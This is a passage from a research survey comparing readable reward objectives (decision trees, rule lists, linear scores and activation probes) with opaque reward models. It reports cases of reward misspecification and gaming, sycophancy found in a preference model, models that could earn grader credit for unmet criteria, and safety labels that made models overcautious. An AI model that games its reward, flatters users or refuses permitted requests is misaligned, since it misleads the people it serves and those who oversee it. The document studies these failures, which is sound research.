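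Theory gives a reason to expect losses of this kind from simple rules. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) define simplification as grouping distinguishable cases and giving the whole group its average score. A short tree does this at every leaf. They prove that, when one group of applicants is disadvantaged, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer to that group than the simplified one. For example, a college that ignores admissions essays gives disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays no way to show their skill. Similarly, a tree with one leaf for all medical requests would treat blood thinners and vitamins the same way. But the proof assumes the true value of every case is known. In practice a developer must estimate those values, and 100 safety pairs might be too few for a complex rule to learn them well.

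Experiments on compressed networks provide a rough analogy, but their results differ on whether compression hurts rare cases most. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that removing connections from image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but made them worse on infrequent cases. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested language models on facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and found that the compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the obscure ones. Neither paper tests readable models, which are restricted in a different way.

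### The reply, and a test that could settle it

The flexible model could also be the one that does worse on safety pairs. If it got 50 right and the readable model got 90, the totals would again differ by 0.4 points. The flexible model would look slightly worse, and the totals would not show why. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays whose good average score did not reveal that it had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

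People can also check directly which factors a readable model considers. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the score were transparent, they could see the omission. Likewise, someone who reads a five-question tree can see that no question concerns the danger of stopping a drug, even if the test data contain no such request. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues add that a large Rashomon set gives developers a choice. If hundreds of trees tie on average, developers can pick the one that does best on the 100 safety pairs, provided that at least one tree has the necessary feature.

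This reply depends on readers noticing what is missing, and whether they do is an empirical question. Developers can also test an opaque model on safety pairs once they have thought of collecting them, so reading has a clear advantage only for the cases that nobody thought to test.

To compare the two sides in an experiment, one team could choose several rare but important kinds of request and keep them secret from a second team. It would need about 200 pairs of each kind to reliably detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. If a kind makes up 1% of ordinary traffic, the team would have to search for such pairs deliberately or label 20,000 pairs at random. The second team would fit a flexible objective and a readable one to the same ordinary labels. It would use a modern search method for the readable one, so that a poor algorithm isn't mistaken for a limitation of readable objectives in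 general.

Two groups of auditors would then get equal time, one with the readable objective and the other with the flexible one. Both groups could run any tests they liked and ask for repairs, but only the group with the readable objective could also read it. The first team would score both objectives on its secret pairs before and after the repairs. If the readable objective still trailed on the rare kinds after the repairs, the objection would hold for that form. If it trailed before the audit but not after, the reply would be right that reading makes up for the loss. If the auditors repaired the flexible objective just as well by testing it, readability would have added nothing in that case.

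## Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree can serve as a learned objective if each of its leaves holds a reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such a reward tree from preference pairs. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) refined the method and compared it with neural networks in a simulation of fast jets. Experts recognise good handling when they see it but can't always explain why, so nobody could write the tree by hand.

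### Learning a reward tree in four steps

The judge compares whole flights of up to 25 seconds, but the objective has to give a reward for each second. The simulator describes each second with 30 features, such as altitude, roll angle and distance to a second jet. The method gets from judgments about flights to a tree about seconds in four steps:

1. Estimate a return, or total reward, for each flight. The method fits one number per flight with the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing the numbers that make the judge's choices most probable.
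2. Assign a reward to each leaf. The method spreads each flight's return evenly over its seconds. A leaf's reward is the average over all the seconds that fall into it.
3. Grow the tree. Starting from a single leaf, the method tries every question of the form "is this feature above this threshold?" and adds the one that leaves the fewest preference pairs misjudged. It stops when no single question helps or when the tree has 100 leaves.
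4. Prune the tree. The method removes questions one at a time until a single leaf remains. Of all the versions along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest total of (share of pairs misjudged) + α × (number of leaves).

Step 1 is possible because each flight takes part in about ten comparisons, whereas a chatbot's reply usually takes part in only one.

To illustrate step 2, suppose three 20-second flights have estimated returns of 20, 10 and −10, or 1, 0.5 and −0.5 per second. A leaf for "altitude above 50 and distance below 70" contains four seconds of the best flight, two of the middle one and four of the worst, so its reward is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.3. Anyone can redo this sum and see which flights the 0.3 came from. But spreading each return evenly is crude, because every second gets the same credit even if a flight won its comparisons because of its last three seconds.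 A leaf can therefore get a high reward just because good flights tend to pass through it, which is one way a spurious term can enter a tree.

In step 4, α is the penalty for each leaf. Bewley and colleagues used 0.005, so a leaf has to correct about one pair in 200 to stay in the tree.

After each of the agent's flights, the judge compares the new flight with some earlier ones, and the method rebuilds the tree from scratch using all the comparisons so far. The agent then plans its next flight to collect as much reward from that tree as it can.

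### Results on three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues set three tasks. In Follow, the agent turns onto the straight course of a second jet and stays on it. In Chase, it pursues a jet that moves erratically, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway. The researchers wrote a true reward for each task, which a simulated judge used to label 1,000 preference pairs drawn from 200 flights. They repeated every run ten times. The trees settled at around 20 leaves, and the comparison neural networks had three layers of 256 units.

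The researchers measured behaviour with a regret ratio:

regret ratio = (return of an agent trained on the true reward − return of the agent trained on the learned one) / (return of an agent trained on the true reward − return of an agent acting at random).

The true reward determines all of these returns. A ratio of 0 means that the learned objective was as good to train on as the true reward, and 1 means it was no better than acting at random. These are the medians over ten runs:

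| Task | Neural network | Tree | Tree with the older growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The negative ratio for Chase means that agents trained on the network flew slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, as measured by the true reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may give an agent more useful guidance on the way to the goal. The best of the ten Chase trees also had a negative ratio, −0.011.

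The trees lose performance on every task, by about 4% to 12% of the distance between expert and random behaviour. The last column suggests that part of such a loss can come from the search rather than the tree form. The older growth rule, from CART, picks questions that make the estimated returns within each leaf as similar as possible. Choosing questions by the number of misjudged pairs instead cut the regret on Follow by more than half. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also tried a growth rule based on the Bradley–Terry penalty, but it took far more computation and tended to overfit. All of these rules are greedy, so better trees of the same size may exist.

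The gap between tree and network was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. It was smallest on Land, whose true reward has the most terms and several abrupt thresholds. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees lose less as the true reward becomes less linear, though they point out that three tasks can't establish this. The pattern would make sense, because a tree can express a threshold with one split but needs many leaves to approximate a slope.

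The simulated judge's labeling error rate could reach about 20% before either kind of objective led to clearly worse flying. The network's advantage in regret tended to shrink as labels became noisier or scarcer, as one would expect if the narrower class has the smaller estimation error. However, this judge added up rewards exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, and people may not.

On Follow and Land, the trees ranked more preference pairs correctly than the networks did, but the agents trained with the trees' rewards flew worse. These pairs were used to fit the trees, so the trees may have partly memorised them. Another plausible explanation is that the reward is constant within each leaf. An agent 60 units from the jet it should follow may get the same reward at 55 units, so it has no incentive to move closer until it can anticipate crossing the next threshold. A tree can therefore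 rank whole flights well but guide the agent poorly from one second to the next.

### What the Chase tree contains

The true reward for Chase uses four features. The agent should stay 20 units from the other jet, keep it in view and fly upright, and it receives a large penalty for dropping below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues examined the best of their ten trees for this task, a tree with 17 leaves.

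The tree learned the altitude limit almost exactly. Its leaf for altitudes below 50 has a low reward, and the agent broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. Since leaves are averages, the researchers could trace this rule to its evidence. The leaf contains 30 seconds from four flights. In 49 comparisons, the judge chose between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had been in the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and always preferred the flight that had stayed out of the lower leaf. A reader might worry that a safety rule depends on four flights, and could ask for more flights.

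The tree had not learned the ideal distance. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so none of its splits separates a jet 20 units away from one 5 units away. That would be a serious omission for real aircraft, but the regret ratio, which measures behaviour, did not reveal it. By that measure, this was the best of the ten trees, and training on it worked slightly better than training on the true reward.

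The tree also splits on features that the true reward ignores, such as how fast the gap between the jets is growing. These splits are errors relative to the true reward, but they may have helped, because an agent that avoids falling behind will usually end up at a better distance. One leaf is harder to justify. It contains a single second of the eighth-best flight in the data, and it has a high reward even though the other jet was more than 73 units away at that moment.

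Someone with only the network would have had to test it to find these faults. But the people who read the tree had also written the true reward, so they knew which distance to look for. It is less clear what a reader who didn't know the true reward would have noticed.

### Trees learned from people

Bewley and Lecue had earlier collected preferences from 62 people on four simple simulated tasks, with about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of human time. Agents trained on the resulting trees did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated labels at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but they failed on the other two tasks.

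In one failure, a robot car that was supposed to drive to a goal sometimes made no attempt to reach it and stayed near the horizontal line where it had started. The tree shows why the car did this. Its first two tests sensibly reward being close to the goal, but further down, the tree penalises leaving a narrow band around the starting line and gives a positive reward for facing away from the goal inside that band.

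The researchers traced the penalty to how they had generated the examples. The car always started out facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was also to the right. Most successful drives therefore went straight ahead and stayed inside the band. The judges preferred those drives because they reached the goal, and step 2 credited every second of them, including the seconds that merely stayed in the band. The penalty is thus a spurious term, as defined earlier, and it appears in the tree as two thresholds. However, the researchers read the tree after they had seen the car misbehave.

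In a separate experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. At first the researchers stopped updating the tree after 100 attempts. The landing agent's tree then rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more attempts, that person saw the crashes and preferred gentler landings, and the new tree penalised falling too fast.

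### Differentiable trees

These methods need someone to define the features in advance. For video, nobody knows which features to define. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained trees directly on raw inputs, using the same gradient methods that train neural networks. To make this possible, they replaced each yes–no question with a probability. For an input x, the chance of going left at a question is

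P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b))),

where training adjusts the weights w and the offset b, and β sets how sharp the question is. Every input now reaches every leaf with some probability. The "soft" reward averages all the leaves by those probabilities, while the "hard" reward takes only the most probable leaf. If an input has a 70% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, its soft reward is 0.7 and its hard reward is 1. A person can trace the hard reward to a few decisions, but the soft one depends on the whole tree.

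Kalra and Brown's clearest example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole. The simulated judge's criteria were that the pole stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart got that far. Kalra and Brown fitted a tree with three questions and mapped how the answer to each one varied with pole angle and cart position. The answers depended mostly on the angle, and none of the questions marked the edge of the track.

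In ordinary tests the omission did no harm. Agents trained on the hard reward scored a perfect 200, compared with an average of 156 for agents trained on a neural network's reward. But when the cart started near the edge of the track, agents trained on the tree's reward scored 8 and those trained on the network's scored 21, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. Both objectives had the fault, and the maps showed it before anyone trained an agent.

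Results on two Atari games were more mixed. Each question in these trees contains a small neural network, so the researchers could not read it directly. Instead, they sorted game screens by how likely the question was to send them left, and compared the two extremes. In Breakout, where a player scores by hitting bricks, the tree rewarded screens on which bricks were already missing. In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward to screens with the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy, perhaps because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on that tree went to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network did the same, but the researchers could only find that out by running the training.

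The trees also performed worse here. Kalra and Brown report averages over the middle half of their results, to limit the effect of outliers. By this measure, the best tree scored 29 on Breakout against the network's 49, and 95 on Beam Rider against the network's 255. Both trees used the soft reward, which is harder to trace. The researchers suspect that hard rewards are too sparse to learn from in complex games. A tree's size could also make it hard to inspect. In a world of handwritten digits where the reward was the digit itself, a soft tree with 15 questions achieved 97.3% of the best possible return, close to the network's 97.7%, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how the tree sorted the digits.

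### A tree over a language model's ratings

For text, developers can use a network to compute the features and a decision tree for only the last step. Li (2025) retrained the final layer of a reward model with 27 billion parameters to predict people's ratings of replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li then fitted a tree, at most three questions deep, to the differences between two replies' ratings. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better reply, the combined model scored 95.4, compared with 94.3 for the original. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters rose from 93.1 to 94.5.

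The scores suggest that the final step can be a small tree without an obvious loss of accuracy. They do not show that the tree improved the model, because the network had also received extra training on the ratings and Li did not test that training without the tree.

A reader may not learn from this tree why one reply was preferred. Its top split compares how helpful the two replies are. Suppose the tree compares the bare note about blood thinners with the note that includes a warning. None of the five ratings measures danger, so the tree can get this pair right only if the network already rates the warning as helpful or correct. The tree would then show greater helpfulness as the reason for the choice, and the real reason would remain inside the network.

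Trees that split on rating differences can also produce circular preferences. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful reply if the difference in helpfulness is above 0.03, and otherwise picks the more correct one. Reply A has a helpfulness of 2.00 and a correctness of 3, B has 2.02 and 2, and C has 2.04 and 1. The tree prefers A to B and B to C on correctness, but C to A on helpfulness. A developer who wants to train on such a tree needs a single score for each reply, so they would have to break the cycle.

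Li's trees are more informative about judges. Li fitted one tree to human choices and others to the choices of language models on the same pairs. The trees for humans and GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and coherence. The tree for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, split first on verbosity. A developer planning to use that model as a cheap source of labels could see from the first split that its judgments tend to depend on a reply's level of detail.

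### Rule lists and the cost of counting

In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the case. A rule list is a special kind of tree, because each question either decides the case or leads to the next question. The three rules for predicting arrests in Florida form such a list. Lists are easier to read aloud than trees, but the order of the rules matters, because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has decided.

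*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) makes precise a limitation that lists and small trees share. Suppose an odd number d of considerations each favour reply A or reply B, and a majority rule chooses the reply that more of them favour. Clifford and colleagues prove that any tree that always matches this rule has at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

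Suppose a decision tree computes the majority verdict of 31 considerations, each favouring A or B. The path to any leaf with verdict A must include at least 16 considerations that favour A, since otherwise the unchecked ones could all favour B and reverse the majority. At most 15 considerations are therefore unchecked, so the leaf covers at most 2^15 combinations of answers. A wins in half of all 2^31 combinations, or 2^30, so the tree needs at least 2^30/2^15 = 2^15, or 32,768, leaves for A alone. The true number is far higher. A tree that checks the considerations one by one and stops as soon as the majority is certain has about 601 million leaves.

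A tree that follows a fixed order of priority needs far fewer leaves. It first tests whether the most important consideration favours A, favours B or does not apply. If the consideration favours either option, the tree stops. Otherwise, it moves on to the next consideration. Each consideration adds two leaves, and one more covers the case where none applies, so a tree with d considerations has 2d + 1 leaves, or 63 for 31 considerations.

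Limiting a tree to a readable size therefore favours precedence over counting, intentionally or not. Clifford and colleagues found this tendency in trees they fitted to votes by written principles. After they refined the principles, the trees agreed with a fixed priority order on 95.5% of test pairs and with a majority vote on 83.7%. The trees were also slightly less accurate than the majority vote.

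The lemma concerns exact agreement, but with many weak and unrelated reasons, a small tree doesn't come very close either. A tree that takes the majority of just five considerations has 20 leaves. If all 31 considerations are independent and equally likely to favour either reply, this tree agrees with the full majority only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real considerations overlap (a clearer reply is often also better organised), so the tree would probably agree more often in practice.

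Whether precedence is a fault depends on what people want. If stopping a drug could cause a stroke, a note that warns of this should win even if a note without the warning is shorter, friendlier and better formatted. A majority vote over these features could choose the note without the warning. But between two poems about a goldfish, one may win because it is a little funnier, scans a little better and has a slightly less obvious ending, with no single reason being decisive. A short tree has to drop most of those reasons, while a weighted sum can include them all with only one number for each.

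### Rules as rewards for language models

Developers have already trained language models on rules, usually adding up the results in some way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method whose rules cover how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests. Ordinary preference labels had caused problems with such requests. For example, when annotators ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to people elsewhere.

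The method breaks the desired behaviour into yes–no statements called propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply is judgmental". Rules then sort combinations of propositions into tiers. In a simplified example for requests the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good and any reply that complies is unacceptable. Precedence applies here again, since a reply that complies is unacceptable however polite it is.

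A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition and each tier applies. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with 18 to 23 terms depending on whether the chatbot should refuse, decline with sympathy or comply. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial replies whose correct ranking followed from the rules. They then added this reward to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

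Models trained this way scored 97.1 on a measure that is high only if a model is both safe and willing to answer harmless requests. Models trained on human safety labels scored 91.7, and models trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. The human labels had made models overcautious, an error that the restricted form seems to have prevented here.

But only part of this objective is readable. The helpfulness score comes from an opaque network, and the rules depend on the grader's judgments. On 518 hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. Even at 93.6%, a rule that depends on three propositions would have all three right only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. Someone who assumes that the reward follows the rules would therefore often be wrong about a particular reply.

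Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, went further and replaced the reward model altogether. Their reward is a tree with a single question, whether a request is open-ended, and a short formula in each branch:

- Open-ended requests: (words/100) × (share of three-word sequences that are not repeats) × (relevance to the request).
- Other requests: (share of three-word sequences that are not repeats) × (relevance to a reference answer, rescaled).

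A 200-word reply in which 90% of the three-word sequences are unique would score 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, multiplied by its relevance. Because the terms are multiplied, a long, off-topic reply scores low. In the researchers' tests, multiplying the terms worked better than adding them.

They built the formula up piece by piece and used each version to train a language model. Every 500 steps, they scored its replies with a strong opaque reward model that had no part in the training. When they rewarded length alone, the scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the 5,000. Penalising repetition made the fall much smaller. When they also included relevance and the question about request type, the scores kept rising. The trained models also often improved more than models trained on a strong public reward model.

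The success was judged by another model, which probably favours long answers. Kim and Seo's formula would reward the longer reply to any open-ended request if it stayed relevant. It would therefore tend to favour a warning in both the note about blood thinners and the note to the gym. A person also can't work out the scores by hand, because a network computes relevance and GPT-4 classifies requests as open-ended or not. When the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's classifications, they agreed with about 83.

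Since 2025, much of this work has turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader checks one at a time. Mu and colleagues wrote rules for whole categories of request, whereas newer methods use a separate rubric for each request. Clifford and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) as an example. The rubric for the blood-thinner request could include "advises the user to speak to the clinic before stopping", and the rubric for the gym request could omit it, which would remove the need for a general rule about danger. *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic criteria to help train a reward model that writes out its reasoning.

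Rubrics for single requests avoid much of the fidelity loss of short trees, because each can have its own criteria and weights. But they make the whole objective harder to inspect, since 10,000 training requests with ten criteria each produce 100,000 criteria. A person can check any one rubric in a minute and still not know whether the full collection rewards warnings too often. A model may also learn to get credit from the grader for criteria it hasn't met.

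### The blood-thinner request as a tree and as a list

A tree that handles both the blood thinners and the gym membership needs only two questions. Does the reply contain a warning? If not, it scores 0. If it does, is the thing the user wants to stop dangerous to stop? If so, the reply scores +2, and otherwise −1. The same objective as a rule list is:

1. If the reply contains no warning, it scores 0.
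2. If stopping is dangerous, it scores +2.
3. Otherwise, it scores −1.

Suppose that judges also disliked warnings to people who say they are well, and that developers add the rule "if the user feels fine, the reply scores −1". The rule changes nothing if they place it below rule 2, because rule 3 already gives those replies −1. But if they place it above rule 2, it applies to the user who feels fine and wants to stop taking their blood thinners, and the chatbot learns to write the bare note. Because the rule's effect depends on its position, a reader who checks each rule separately could approve a list that gets the dangerous case wrong.

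Learning the two questions from preferences is harder than writing them down. Suppose half the training pairs concern things that are dangerous to stop, and judges always prefer the reply with the warning in those pairs and the reply without it in the others. Asking only about the warning gets half the pairs right, no better than guessing. Asking only about the danger can't distinguish the two replies in a pair, because both answer the same request. The two questions together get every pair right, but there is no good reason for a method that adds one question at a time to start with either.

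Real data would rarely be so evenly balanced, and pruning can remove questions that matter only in rare cases. Suppose only one pair in 250 concerns something dangerous to stop. The method would first learn that warnings score −1, which is right for 99.6% of the pairs. Asking about danger could correct the remaining 0.4%, but under the penalty per leaf that Bewley and colleagues set, a leaf has to correct 0.5%, so pruning would remove the question. The finished tree would penalise every warning, including the one about blood thinners, and a reader could see this in a single line.

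## Linear scores over named features and hidden activations

A short tree has to drop most of the small reasons that make one poem better than another. A linear score can keep them all, because it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Some linear objectives use named features, such as "contains a warning", so a person can read from the weights what the objective rewards. Others use a neural network's activations, often thousands of them. Anyone could still do the sum, but they couldn't learn what makes a reply good from a weight of 0.3 on the 1,107th activation. Because researchers call both kinds linear, it is easy to assume wrongly that they are equally readable.

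### Why no pair of weights handles both requests

Consider the blood-thinner and gym requests again, with two named features. "Warning" is 1 if the reply contains a warning and 0 otherwise. "Risk" is 1 if the request involves a risk to health and 0 otherwise. A linear score is then

score = a × warning + b × risk.

For the blood thinners, the reply with the warning scores a + b and the bare note scores b, so the difference is a. For the gym membership, the two replies score a and 0, so the difference is again a. No value of a can match the judges' preferences in both cases, because a must be positive for the warning to win in the first request and negative for the bare note to win in the second.

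Changing b or replacing b × risk with a more complicated function of the request wouldn't help, because anything that depends only on the request cancels. More data would only give a more precise estimate of a, which would still be a compromise between the two kinds of request. Suppose 80% of the training pairs resemble the gym request and judges always choose as expected. The best-fitting a is then ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and the formula predicts that only 20% of judges want the warning about blood thinners.

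Adding the product of the two features solves the problem:

score = −1 × warning + 3 × (warning × risk).

A warning is now worth −1 for the gym and −1 + 3 = +2 for the blood thinners, as in the original example. Fitting this formula is also easier than growing the equivalent tree one question at a time, because a regression fits all the weights at once.

However, someone has to add the product to the list of features. With 20 features of requests and 20 of replies, there are 400 such products, and another 3,800 that combine two features of the request with one of the reply, such as a warning to a user who is taking a risk but has already spoken to the clinic. A developer could instead replace the product with a single feature, "warns about a real danger". The formula stays short, but the difficult judgment moves from the weights to the features, because whoever rates that feature has to know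 that stopping blood thinners is dangerous.

### Predicting preferences from named features

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how well a formula of this kind predicts real choices. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and scored each feature −1, 0 or +1. The researchers then fitted one weight per feature using logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear score.

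The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. An opaque preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%. The 23 weights therefore kept nearly all of the opaque model's improvement over guessing. But GPT-4 had read the text and rated the features, and it may well have understood the replies better than the older preference model did. The result shows only that the last step of the judgment, combining the ratings, can be a short sum.

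The weights still showed that, other things being equal, judges tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, so the researchers had a specific fault to look for in an opaque model, the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these data. They tested it on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases it preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred the correction.

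Individual weights can mislead when two features usually occur together, because a regression can move weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions. Sharma and colleagues had one feature for matching beliefs the user stated and another for matching beliefs the user implied, so they reported only the combined effect. Someone who looked at just one of the two weights might have concluded that agreeing with the user hardly mattered.

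A single weight also averages over situations in which people want different things. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. For each kind of claim, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the difference for moral and interpersonal claims was +3.3 points when the claim was contested and −2.3 when it was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own requests, the figures were +19.6 and +23.4.

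If the change of sign in Community Alignment is real, the blood-thinner problem occurs in actual preference data. No single weight on agreement would be right for both kinds of claim, so the formula would need a product of agreement and validity. The −2.3 margin is small enough that it might be due to chance, but the margin for agreement with unsupported claims that users made about themselves was also negative, and larger, at −7.7.

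The choice of who rates the features matters too. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, fitted a linear score to 13 named features and, on some data, the reply's length. One version used ratings from GPT-3.5 and another used ratings from Flan-T5, a smaller language model. The table shows the three largest weights in each version on HH-RLHF:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5's ratings | Weight with Flan-T5's ratings |
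|---|---|---|
| fail-to-consider-context | not in the top three | 0.420 |
| helpfulness | 0.246 | not in the top three |
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |

Both versions used the same human choices, so the differences come from the raters. With GPT-3.5's ratings, the most important feature is "helpfulness", which is also the least informative because it is close to a synonym for what the objective was supposed to explain.

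With Flan-T5's ratings, the largest weight is a positive one on "fail-to-consider-context". It almost certainly means that judges like replies that do consider the context, because those replies evidently get the high ratings on this feature. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what they can create with the programming language Java. GPT-3.5 rated a proper explanation 2.1 on the feature and the one-word answer "Robots" −0.2. A reader who trusted the feature's name and the weight's sign would wrongly conclude that judges like replies that ignore the context.

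The formula has so few weights that it at least needs little data. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate samples and found that the two linear scores agreed closely once each was trained on more than about 500 comparisons, whereas ordinary preference models needed far more. Fewer weights can also leave less room for spurious terms.

Developers can automate the choice of features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features in text without using preference labels. These features predicted preferences about as well as the same number of Go and colleagues' features, and better when the automatic list was longer. A longer list is harder to read, and its weights are more likely to overlap.

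### Scores computed from activations

The proof about blood thinners doesn't apply to a linear probe, because a network computes its activations from the request and the reply together. Some combination of activations may be high only when a reply warns about a real danger, and a probe that gives this combination a positive weight can get both requests right. In that case the network has in effect already computed the product, but nobody can tell this from the probe's weights.

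The weights don't have a fixed meaning, either. Suppose a probe has inputs x and y and computes 2x + 4y. If we replace the inputs with their sum and difference, the formula 3(x + y) − 1(x − y) gives the same score, but one of the weights is now negative. If the inputs were named features, we would know which ones we cared about, but with activations there is often no reason to prefer either version unless something like a sparse autoencoder first turns them into features that people can name.

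In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how little such a simple formula can reveal. Their objective takes a frozen vision-language model, which processes both images and text, averages the activations at one layer, and computes a weighted sum of the averages. The smallest version has 2,048 weights. They trained the objective to prefer a real caption to an edited copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue.

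Two probes trained on different subsets of these edits scored almost the same on a benchmark of human preferences, 59.7% and 60.3%. But on a test of which reply contained hallucinations (things not in the image), they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. In one benchmark category, a probe could do well or badly just by favouring replies of a certain length. A probe on the smallest network scored 99.8% there and one on a network four times as large scored 18.7%, because their scores correlated with length in opposite directions. The researchers found both differences by running tests, and could not have found them by inspecting the weights.

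For text, some probes predict human preference with only modest accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a network with 2.6 billion parameters picked the preferred HH-RLHF reply 61.5% of the time. An earlier version reported figures as high as 95.2%, which the author withdrew. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports accuracy of 58% to 62% on the same dataset and 75% to 80% on Nectar.

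The latter paper's probes have probably lost a good deal of predictable signal. The paper suggests that they are close to the limit set by label noise, because annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, but the agreement between two judges is usually lower than the best possible accuracy. If each judge has a 75.5% chance of choosing the more popular reply, two judges agree 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of the time, while an objective that always picked the more popular reply would match 75.5% of the labels. Sharma and colleagues' 71.3%, on the helpfulness part of the dataset, is also well above 63%.

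### Frozen features against full training

Developers can also train the network along with the final score, which lets the activations adapt to the preference data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared this with leaving the network frozen. The comparison used a language model with 2 billion parameters and tested accuracy on pairs from Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, and on two tests from other sources.

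| Training pairs | Network | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the trained network did better than the frozen one on familiar data but worse on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to distorted features. The final layer starts with random weights, so unless the network is frozen, the first updates can push its activations in arbitrary directions and damage what it had learned from ordinary text.

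The advantage appeared on only one of the two shifted tests, and it disappeared with more data. Using 50 times as much data raised the frozen network's accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the trained network. The smaller gain reflects approximation error, a limit set by the frozen features that more labels could not remove.

Yang and colleagues also protected the features without freezing the network, by training another version to keep generating text while it learned preferences. With 8,000 pairs, this version scored 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8 on the three tests, better than both alternatives. The comparison is not a pure test of linear scores, because the paper describes the frozen network's final layer as nonlinear in one place and linear in another, and the trained networks in the main experiments used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights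 instead of all the original ones.

How much a frozen network loses seems to depend on what the labels measure. Unfreezing the network added 11 points when Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 curated preference pairs, but a frozen network did as well as a fully trained one when they trained on edited captions. The network probably already represented whether a caption matched its image, so the probe only had to find that information.

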